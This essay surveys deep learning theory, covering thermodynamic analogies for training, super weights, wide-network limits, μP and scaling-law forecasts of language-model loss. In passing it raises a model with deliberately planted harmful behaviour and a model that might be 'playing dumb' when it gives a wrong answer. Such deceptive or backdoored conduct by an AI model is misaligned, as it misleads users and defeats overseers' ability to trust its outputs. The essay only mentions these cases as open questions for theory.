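If a is 2 and η is 0.1, then h is ten steps, after which the learning rate has fallen to a quarter of its original value. This schedule gave the lowest loss in a simulation with 10,000 equally steep directions. When the steepness varied, no single value of h suited every direction. Liu and colleagues point out that some of the best schedules other researchers had found for language models have a similar shape.

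The distance travelled downstream should depend mainly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.0012 should then cover about the same distance as two thousand at 0.0006. GPT-2 roughly followed this rule at three learning rates, but only early in training. Rules like this could replace some of the costly trial and error that Hanin hoped a theory would remove.

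The two theories do not combine into a single thermodynamics of networks. The river-valley model ignores weight decay, so it has nothing corresponding to pressure. Sadrtdinov and colleagues list several other definitions of a network's temperature, including one based on the ratio of weights to training examples and another that gives each layer its own temperature. These definitions may disagree, whereas any two good thermometers in the same gas give the same reading.

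### One weight among billions

No molecule in a gas matters much more than the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that some language models have individual weights that do, which they called "super weights". In Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, setting a single super weight to zero raised the perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%. Setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The critical weights that Subramanian and colleagues later removed from the OLMo models are also super weights.

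Super weights occur in particular layers, usually early in the network, where they multiply an already large signal into an enormous one. Later layers pass this signal along almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. Without this signal, the model gives too much probability to very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81%. With the super weight removed, its most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous signal without restoring the super weight recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must have other effects.

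Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. Their method needs only one prompt, so other prompts might reveal different weights. But Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time, so such weights seem to be a fixed part of the model.

Removing the super weight raised Llama-7B's loss by ln(1,211/5.67), or about 5.4. All the bouncing in GPT-2 added less than 0.07 at the highest final learning rate. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but a single weight seems able to matter more than the bouncing of all the weights together, and it is hard to imagine one molecule mattering more than the heat of the whole gas.

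Both theories are consistent with this, because they describe the small random movements of weights during training, and noise is very unlikely to push a weight to a value that raises the loss so much. The damage would also barely affect the gas law, since even a weight a hundred times the typical size contributes only about one part in 100,000 to the sum of a billion squared weights. But two samples of the same gas with equal pressure, volume and temperature behave alike, whereas two copies of Llama-7B with almost identical norms can differ so much that one produces sensible text and the other gibberish.

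Many newer language models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few of these experts can be critical too. Removing ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cut its score on a mathematics test from 97.6% to 4%, while removing experts at random left the score at 98%. Removing the ten raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 3.33 to 5.18, so someone who measured only perplexity could have badly underestimated the damage.

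Some models are less fragile when single weights are removed. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reported that of the mixture-of-experts models he tested, only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text when he removed its candidate super weights. He suspects that the others spread their computation more evenly, but did not test this. Design also affects the enormous signals. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that adding a gate to the part of the network that combines information from different tokens kept the signals in early layers fairly small. Engineers may therefore be able to make networks more like gases in this respect.

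### The same numbers, different answers

Suppose someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout CIFAR-10 and retrains the same network from scratch. The new network will label cats as dogs, but the norm, noise, entropy and loss will be the same as before, apart from random variation, because the task is equally hard.

Thermodynamic laws can help a developer predict how large the weights will become and how widely they will fluctuate, and decide how best to lower the learning rate. But the developer cannot use them to determine which of these two networks training has produced. That requires a theory that predicts outputs from the training data, and theories of very wide networks are attempts at one.

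## What can theories of very wide networks predict?

Theories of very wide networks contain equations for a network's outputs, so theorists can use them to distinguish a network that labels cats as dogs from one that labels them correctly. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer. Theorists let this number go to infinity, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to a real tank of gas. In this limit, theorists can sometimes solve the equations of training exactly.

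### A wide network before training

Take a network with a single layer of n neurons between input and output. Neuron i multiplies the input x by its weights wᵢ, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function φ. One output neuron then adds up the n signals, each scaled by a weight aᵢ:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

Before training, the developer draws every weight independently at random, with the aᵢ equally likely to be positive or negative. The n terms are therefore independent and alike, as molecules had to be for the gas laws to hold. If each term has variance v, their sum has variance nv, so dividing the sum by √n gives an output with variance v at any width.

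The output also follows a bell curve more and more closely as n grows. We can see this from λ(k), the function in Cramér's theorem. For one term, λ(k) = vk²/2 + ck⁴/24 plus higher powers, where c depends on the shape of the distribution. Independent terms simply add, so for the output the function is

n λ(k/√n) = vk²/2 + ck⁴/(24n) + …

As n grows, everything but the k² part disappears, which leaves a bell curve. Radford Neal pointed this out for networks in the mid-1990s. In *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*, Halverson (2024) derives the same 1/n correction and notes that the argument covers many other designs, including deep networks and the attention layers of language models, because they too add up many similar random parts.

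Suppose φ passes positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones, and all the initial weights are drawn from bell curves. With 1,000 neurons, a bell curve describes ordinary outputs almost exactly. Six standard deviations from the mean, the true probability is about twice what the bell curve gives, so even here the approximation is worst in the tail.

The outputs for any two inputs x and x′ also follow a joint bell curve, whose covariance is the average of a²φ(w·x)φ(w·x′). This covariance function therefore describes all the random networks a developer might start from, however many weights they have.

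The output itself is not self-averaging. Its variance across seeds is v however many neurons the network has, so two very large networks with different training seeds start out giving different answers about the same photograph. The distribution of answers across seeds does become predictable as the networks get wider.

### An equation for training

Suppose a developer trains the network by gradient descent on the squared error, L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the desired output for training example xᵢ. If the steps are very small, each weight θⱼ changes at the rate

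dθⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ.

The output on any input x changes because all the weights change, so by the chain rule

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ).

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If K is large for two photographs, training on one strongly changes the network's output on the other.

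So far this is true of any network, but K normally changes during training and the equation is then no easier to solve than before. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that for networks of the kind above, K stops changing as the width goes to infinity. K is also a sum of a great many small terms, so unlike the output it is self-averaging, and every seed gives almost the same K. With the training examples collected into a list, the equation becomes

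df/dt = −K(f − y),

with the solution f(t) = y + e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y).

For example, suppose K is 1 between each of two training photographs and itself, and 0.8 between the two. The average of their errors shrinks as e^(−1.8t), and the difference between their errors as e^(−0.2t). Suppose also that y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and that the outputs start at zero. If both photographs show cats, the error falls to 1% of its starting size by t = 2.6. If one shows a cat and the other a dog, the error takes until t = 23 to fall that far. The network therefore takes about nine times as long to learn different labels for two similar photographs as to learn the same label for both.

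The same equation predicts the network's output for a photograph it has never seen. Suppose K is 0.9 between the new photograph and the cat and 0.8 between it and the dog. After long training, the output is 0.72 times the cat's label plus 0.22 times the dog's, or 0.5, so the network leans towards "cat". For a network trained with the labels swapped, the theory predicts −0.5 instead.

Real networks start with random outputs rather than zero, so these figures are averages over seeds. In *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Yaida shows that the trained outputs again follow a bell curve, with a mean and variance that theorists can calculate. He also notes that the details of the training algorithm don't affect the result in this limit, which is a warning sign because they matter a good deal in practice.

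According to Simon and colleagues, calculations of this kind accurately predict the test error of networks in this regime. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (adjusting an already trained model for a new use) comes close to this regime, though pre-training does not.

### Letting the neurons change

The trouble is that each neuron barely changes during training. Because the output is divided by √n, each weight affects it by only about 1/√n, and gradient descent moves each weight by a similarly small amount. But the n small moves are coordinated, so together they change the output by n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. In a network with a million neurons, each neuron changes by about a tenth of a percent while the network goes from random answers to a perfect fit.

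That keeps K constant, but it also makes the limit a poor description of most networks. Trained networks usually develop neurons that respond to useful patterns in the data, which researchers call feature learning. In this limit, the neurons keep responding to the random patterns they started with, and training only adjusts how the network combines them, which makes it a kind of linear regression. Simon and colleagues write that using the limit often leads theorists to overestimate how many examples a network needs. They compare training in this limit to bending a material with a small force, which leaves its internal structure unchanged, and feature learning to using a large force that changes the structure permanently.

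Around 2018, several groups found that dividing the output by n instead of √n gives a different limit:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The random terms now cancel almost completely at the start of training, so the output is close to zero. For the network to produce anything useful, its neurons have to move far enough to stop cancelling. If the developer also raises the learning rate in proportion to n, the neurons move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens.

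The mean-field theory of networks tracks the density ρ(a, w), the share of neurons that have each combination of weights, rather than each individual neuron. The network's output is the average of aφ(w·x) over ρ. Training changes each neuron's weights in response to the errors, which depend on the other neurons only through the output. The current ρ therefore determines how ρ changes, as the density of a gas would if each molecule were subject only to the average pull of all the others. The equation for ρ still includes the training examples, because the errors depend on them.

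Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from earlier work that shows the difference. A "teacher" network with three neurons produced the correct answers, and a "student" with 200 neurons learned to imitate it from inputs with two coordinates. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Both students had the same width, so width alone does not determine which theory applies.

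For a few years, the mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and colleagues extended it to deep networks with a set of rules called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, whose main idea follows from how sums grow. A neuron in the middle of a deep network adds up n signals from the previous layer. Its initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the total grows as √n. The changes made by training line up with the signals, so their total grows as n. Increasing n from 250 to 8,000 makes the random part 5.7 times larger and the trained part 32 times larger.

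To keep both parts steady, the initial weights must shrink as 1/√n and the changes to them as 1/n. Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, so with Adam the learning rate for these layers must also fall as 1/n. Other layers need different rules, and together the rules let every layer change as much as it can without the signals growing out of control as the network gets wider.

### How close real networks are to the limit

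Real networks have finite width, and the error from treating them as infinitely wide depends on depth as well as width. In a simplified network whose layers only multiply their input by random weights, each layer of n neurons multiplies the squared size of a signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared size has a variance of about 2L/n. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the squared size varies between random seeds by about 14%. With a thousand such layers, it varies by a factor of about four. The current in the disordered wire varied for the same reason, since it was also a product of many random factors.

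Roberts, Yaida and Hanin built their theory around this ratio of depth to width. They start from the infinitely wide network with a constant kernel and add corrections in powers of L/n. Yaida describes three cases:

- When the ratio is close to zero, the network is simple but learns no features.
- When it is small but not negligible, K changes during training, the network learns features, and the training algorithm affects the result.
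- When it is too large, the network is chaotic and developers can't train it.

The book's recommendations are mostly practical. A LessWrong post about it, *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, gives the example of learning rates, which should differ between layers and between types of weight. The theory makes the useful and testable prediction that if a developer ignores this, performance will vary more from one random seed to the next.

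Transferring settings from small networks to large ones is a more direct test of whether networks approach a limit. Under μP, the best learning rate should stay about the same as a network gets wider. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one, which saves many expensive training runs. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post from 2026, calls this perhaps the clearest practical application of modern deep learning theory and says later work extended it to depth. If the same setting is best at many widths, those networks are probably training in much the same way. But successful transfer is only limited evidence for the rest of the theory, which could still be wrong about nearly everything except the learning rate.

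There is also more than one way to take a network to infinite size. In a language model, each layer adds its contribution to a running signal, and with many layers these contributions have to be scaled down. Dividing them by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it wander randomly. With 100 layers, the first choice scales each contribution to 1% of its original size and the second to 10%. Simon and colleagues report that the two choices lead realistic models to qualitatively different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit matters more. The amount of data matters too, because an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed set of examples perfectly. A theory of how loss depends on size therefore has to let the data grow with the network. Physicists similarly let the number of molecules and the volume grow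 together, but they have only the density to hold fixed.

All this work rests on a belief, which Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Adding neurons may bring a network closer to the infinite one, much as dividing the atmosphere into a finer grid brings weather forecasters closer to the true equations. On this view, a finite size saves computation but usually makes performance worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they could not get any other way.

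Feature learning does not require finite width, since an infinitely wide network also learns features with the mean-field scaling. It vanishes at infinite width in Yaida's theory because of the 1/√n scaling. Feature learning is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis, though nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely.

Huang and Deng (2026) describe the whole field similarly in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They treat a network with far more weights than it needs as the counterpart of a very large gas, in which fluctuations vanish and a few equations describe the whole system. Research has moved from networks whose features stay fixed during training to those whose features change, and they regard the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier. They also warn that some older results borrowed from physics, on why training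 rarely gets stuck at a bad solution, depend on independence assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks.

### The learning mechanics programme

Simon and colleagues want to build these pieces into a science they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence that such a science is possible: some simple networks are exactly solvable, infinite limits are informative, some macroscopic quantities follow simple empirical laws, researchers can separate the effects of different training settings, and different networks develop similar features.

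The solvable cases include networks without the function φ, whose output is just the input multiplied by several tables of weights in turn. These can only represent straight-line relationships, but the way they learn is not simple. With two layers and a suitable starting point, the strength a with which the network has learned a pattern of true strength s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is tiny, then rapid, and then levels off. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network is halfway to learning the stronger one at t = 1.0 and the weaker one at t = 3.5. At t = 2, it has learned the stronger one completely and only 5% of the weaker one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so a toy model like this can explain something about them even though it leaves out most of what they do.

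The best-known measured laws are scaling laws for the loss. Another law describes the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η (200 at a learning rate of 0.01), each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. When researchers train a network using every example at every step, the curvature typically rises to this threshold and then stays close to it. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can explain why the rise stops there and, as of 2025, can closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature rises in such networks.

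One rule found in work on training settings is that if you double both the batch size and the learning rate and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path. This fits the temperature formula for the weights, T = ησ²/2, because doubling the batch halves the variance σ² of the gradient noise, so doubling the learning rate η leaves T unchanged. For Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

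Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will also help with safety. They point out that governments will have trouble regulating a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and a theory might identify the quantities worth describing. They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They expect the theory to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and to specify where it fails. A safety case might have to cover one of these exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately planted harmful behaviour.

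Their preference for average-case predictions follows earlier difficulties with worst-case bounds. Before about 2016, theorists mostly tried to prove bounds on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, by the same LessWrong writer, describes how Zhang and colleagues undermined this approach in 2016. They trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the random labels almost perfectly and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched the random labels on 95.2% of its training images.

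A network that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new photographs, which means an error of 90% on CIFAR-10. A bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the network and the training method must hold for both the true labels and the random ones, so it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points, which makes it correct but useless. Theorists then tried bounds that took the data into account. In the next post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, the writer credits a paper by Nagarajan and Kolter with largely ending hopes for that approach. A commenter objected that textbooks of the time already contained bounds that favour simple solutions, and that Zhang's experiment does not rule these bounds out.

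This history is discouraging for safety, since theorists moved to averages mainly because their bounds were too weak to use, not because averages are enough.

### How much of the data the theories use

The main objection, raised in the online exchange about gases, is that results which hold equally for sensible text and garbage cannot explain what a network learns from sensible text. μP is such a result. It can help someone choose the right learning rate for a chemistry model, but not judge whether the model will assist with a poisoning.

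A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, the same LessWrong writer's critique of Simon and colleagues, pointed out that nearly any collection of molecules behaves like a gas at low enough density, but the stress at which a metal part cracks can depend sensitively on the particular sample. Physicists have learned which properties depend on such details and which do not. The commenter thought that the theory of networks had so far explained things that don't depend on details, such as how to stop signals from dying out or exploding, and that the rest probably depended on the data. Nobody has a principled way to work out from the loss alone that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, even though people can easily see that it is.

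The reply is correct that mean-field theories depend on data, and even the constant-kernel theory does. In the example with two photographs, the outcome depended on their labels and how similar they were. This partly explains Zhang's experiment, since random labels often put similar photographs in different classes, which is slow to learn and doesn't help to classify new ones. Mean-field theory with a changing ρ can go further. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* who works on the subject said that mean-field theory reproduces the method that networks find for modular addition, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The constant kernel does not, and the commenter thought that adding finite-width corrections to it would not help much.

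If that holds up, the theory can predict which of two methods a network will use, which is much closer to what safety requires than predicting the size of its weights. But modular addition is a toy problem with a short exact description, which ordinary text lacks. The constant-kernel theory requires K for every pair of training examples, so it takes in all the data and summarizes little. For a trillion tokens of text, that would be 10²⁴ numbers, more than the number of molecules in a mole of gas.

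In practice, theorists replace the data with simpler inputs, such as random ones in which only a few directions matter. Nothing in these inputs corresponds to being useful or dangerous. A question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix and a request for a poisonous mixture use almost the same words and require the same knowledge, so a coarse statistical description would probably be nearly the same for both. I expect a theory of averages to be better at predicting how accurately a model answers chemistry questions than which of these two requests it will refuse.

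The problem is worse because developers use data to control behaviour. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk about a different mathematical theory of learning, argued that every practical technique for aligning a model is an ordinary training technique with different data. If so, a theory that is vague about data will be vague about what separates a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one.

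Suppose GPT-3 says that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. One reader of *Deep neural networks are not opaque* asked how the theory could show whether the model was mistaken or only playing dumb. The author conceded the point but suggested that a theory might at least supply the concepts needed to define lying. Even a theory that perfectly predicts the distribution over all random starts is not designed to answer questions about one finished network.

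### Had the theory failed?

*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post on learning mechanics, argues that Simon and colleagues made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be useful or broad. According to the post, most of the research has explained what people already knew from experiments. μP is the notable exception, but it could also be derived from a simple toy model or found by trial and error, and engineers told the writer that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models. The programme also does not aim to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, or to provide a tool for auditing one.

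Simon and colleagues had anticipated several objections. One was that decades of theory had produced little, and they answered that deep learning's success is recent and that few people have worked on explaining it compared with other sciences. Another was that the theory is far from explaining language models, and they answered that it can still explain parts of them and provide useful concepts. They agreed that a theory of data is needed and saw it as complementary to their own. Their weakest answer, in the writer's view, was to the possibility that AI will soon do all such research. They replied that human understanding would still help with overseeing it.

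A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when scientists understood hydrogen atoms and a few idealised limits but had no complete theory of matter. Someone who judged those tools by whether they explained the Sun might have given up too early. The writer replied that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the Sun was made of. They also had a good idea of where its energy came from, because four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form. Deep learning has reliable statistical relationships, such as scaling laws, and some rough limiting cases, but no comparable account of how training produces a capable system. I think the writer's argument is stronger, although it only shows that the theory is young and doesn't establish that it is on the wrong track.

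A few days later, the writer partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The writer had thought μP was the work of one brilliant person, then learned that it grew out of earlier research at Google Brain, also called mean-field theory, on how signals travel through random networks. The writer saw this as a tradition in which results built on one another and led to predictions that held up in practice. The writer now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers, but still doubts that anyone is close to explaining why large networks do well on new data, why some designs work better than others, or which features a network will learn.

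A commenter remarked that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, and the writer agreed. The writer had used μP as proof that theory could produce something that works.

None of these theories can yet predict, from a realistic network's design and training data, how quickly its loss will fall as it grows. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems, although they note some progress in 2026. To predict a large language model's loss, developers still have to train smaller models and extrapolate.

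## How predictable is a language model's loss before it is trained?

Researchers can often forecast a large language model's loss quite accurately by extrapolating from smaller models. They fit the smaller models' results with a formula, called a scaling law, that gives the loss as a function of model size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

### How researchers found the laws

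Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of each task's data. In all four, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, which gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Most existing theories predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, so ten times as much data should have cut the error by at least 68%. The measured exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, which means cuts of only 15% to 55%. Better network designs reduced the error but did not make the line steeper.

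In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues studied language models in more detail and reported that loss follows power laws in model size, data and computation. Some of these trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponents as about 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data. Ten times as many weights therefore lowers the loss by about 16%, and ten times as much data by about 20%, as long as nothing else is in short supply. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on size. With ten times as much computation, they recommended 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data.

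In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and concluded instead that size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times as much computation calls for 3.2 times as much of each (recounted in Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues' *Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They used this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 for each weight.

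### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. It is above zero because the preceding words in a text don't fully determine the next one. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of weights reduces A/Nᵃ by 21%.

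The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N⁰·³⁴ is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D⁰·²⁸ is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. Adding both terms to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94, a perplexity of about 6.9.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give:

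| Part of the loss | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 2%, but the data term in one fit is more than twice that in the other. The gap between the totals widens for larger models. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the refit gives a loss of 1.89 and the published constants give 1.81, which no model of any size could reach under the refit.

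Two mistakes affected the published constants. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. With unrounded constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.92. They also averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The early stop also explains their very narrow margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs when they probably had fewer than 500.

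The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the ratio used for Chinchilla and with the Chinchilla paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the Chinchilla paper's practical advice held up under various changes to the analysis.

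### Good fits that disagree

Even without such mistakes, quite different constants can fit the same training runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs with the usual kind of program, which starts from many guesses and adjusts each one until the fit stops improving. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run, the estimates of how much computation a given loss would require differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

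Part of this disagreement arose because the program had not found the best fit. Its answers were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible on the measure it was supposed to minimise. But better programs won't always remove the disagreement. In an example with artificial data, two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, gave estimates of the computation needed that differed 75-fold.

These factors matter less to someone who only wants to predict the loss. At large scales, the loss falls so slowly that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. Under the refit, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.01 would take about 45% more computation, and lowering it by 0.05 would take between eight and nine times as much. A forecast can therefore be very close on the loss and still be badly wrong about the computation needed to reach a particular loss.

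The results also depend on how well developers tune their small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as four million weights under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. When they kept the best of four combinations at each scale, they saw no scaling law. With the best of 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with the best of 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at four million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

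Lourie and colleagues mention that earlier researchers traced the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann to choices like these, including how each group tuned its small models and which weights it counted. In the experiments Lourie's group ran, the choice of which weights to count made little difference.

A scaling law therefore describes the best loss that careful developers can reach, and poorly tuned models have a higher loss than it predicts. Gases differ in this respect, because low-density air in a tank obeys Boyle's law however it was pumped in.

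### Forecasts made in advance

Predicting the loss of a new training run is much harder than fitting a curve to finished ones, but OpenAI attempted it with GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a power law in computation, plus a constant, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used none of its partial results. They predicted the loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. A chart in the report shows GPT-4's loss very close to the predicted curve, but the report gives no figure for the error. OpenAI also kept the model's size and computation secret, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

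Marin, an open AI project, has since provided a more transparent test. In 2026, it published a forecast of its largest Delphi model's final loss before the result was known. It based the forecast on models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest model had 25 billion weights and used 10²³ operations, over 300 times as many. According to the description of one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss.

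That accuracy depended a good deal on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. The Marin team's own forecasts had an average error of 0.018 on a varied collection of text. A plain fit of Hoffmann's formula had an average error of 0.149, which would make the perplexity wrong by about 16%. The best method, which had the advantage of coming after the results were known, used a machine-learning program to correct the formula's errors. Its average error was 0.009, although its error on the largest run was 0.032.

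*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used the Delphi models to predict the loss on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The predictions became inaccurate when too many of the larger models were left out of the fit. The accuracy of a long extrapolation may therefore depend on where it starts, even when all the models follow the same recipe.

Marin also forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion weights, of which it uses 16 billion for any one token. In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that the team had predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the model reached a lower loss, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

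The method works outside language too. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks trained on data from particle physics, then predicted the losses of five later models trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any network in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

### One curve for models of different sizes

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a regularity in the whole course of training as well as in the final loss. They trained models built like language models, with about 10 to 80 million weights, to predict chess moves or pieces of small images. Each model got roughly the amount of data that made the best use of its computation.

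The researchers subtracted the estimated E from each model's loss, leaving the part that more weights or data could remove. They divided this part by its value at the end of training and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of all sizes nearly coincided. Physicists call this a scaling collapse, and they also see it when they rescale measurements of magnets of different sizes near a critical point.

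Hoffmann's formula explains why this can happen. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to N × D. The loss is lowest when a times the size term equals b times the data term. If a and b are equal, the two terms are then equal at the end of training, whatever the size of the model. After a fraction x of the training, the size term is the same but the data term is x⁻ᵇ times its final value. The avoidable loss, relative to where it will finish, is therefore

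(1 + x⁻ᵇ)/2.

This expression does not include N, so it gives the same result for small and large models. If b is 0.35, the avoidable loss is 31% above its final value a quarter of the way through training and 14% above it at the halfway point.

This simple version assumes a constant learning rate. When Qiu and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during training, the curves changed shape but matched each other even more closely. Over much of the later part of training, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between runs of the same model with different seeds. This is possible because they divided each curve by its own final value. A seed that raises the loss shortly before the end of training tends to raise the final loss too, so the division cancels much of the seed's effect.

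The collapse is sensitive to mistakes. For the chess models, the best amount of data grew as about the 1.02 power of the number of weights. When the researchers used an exponent of 1.2 instead, the final losses got only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a full family of language models called Celerity. They used departures from the common curve as an early sign that something had gone wrong in training, and used the curve itself to abandon unpromising settings before the runs finished.

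### Reinforcement learning

All these forecasts cover only ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Developers now also use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the outputs that earn rewards more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

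Researchers usually measure the result by the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off is a natural choice. Khatri and colleagues used

R = R₀ + (P − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᵏ),

where C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the initial share, P is the ceiling, M is the computation that produces half the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and a k of 1. It would solve 40% of the problems when C equals M, 50% when C is three times M, and 56% when C is nine times M.

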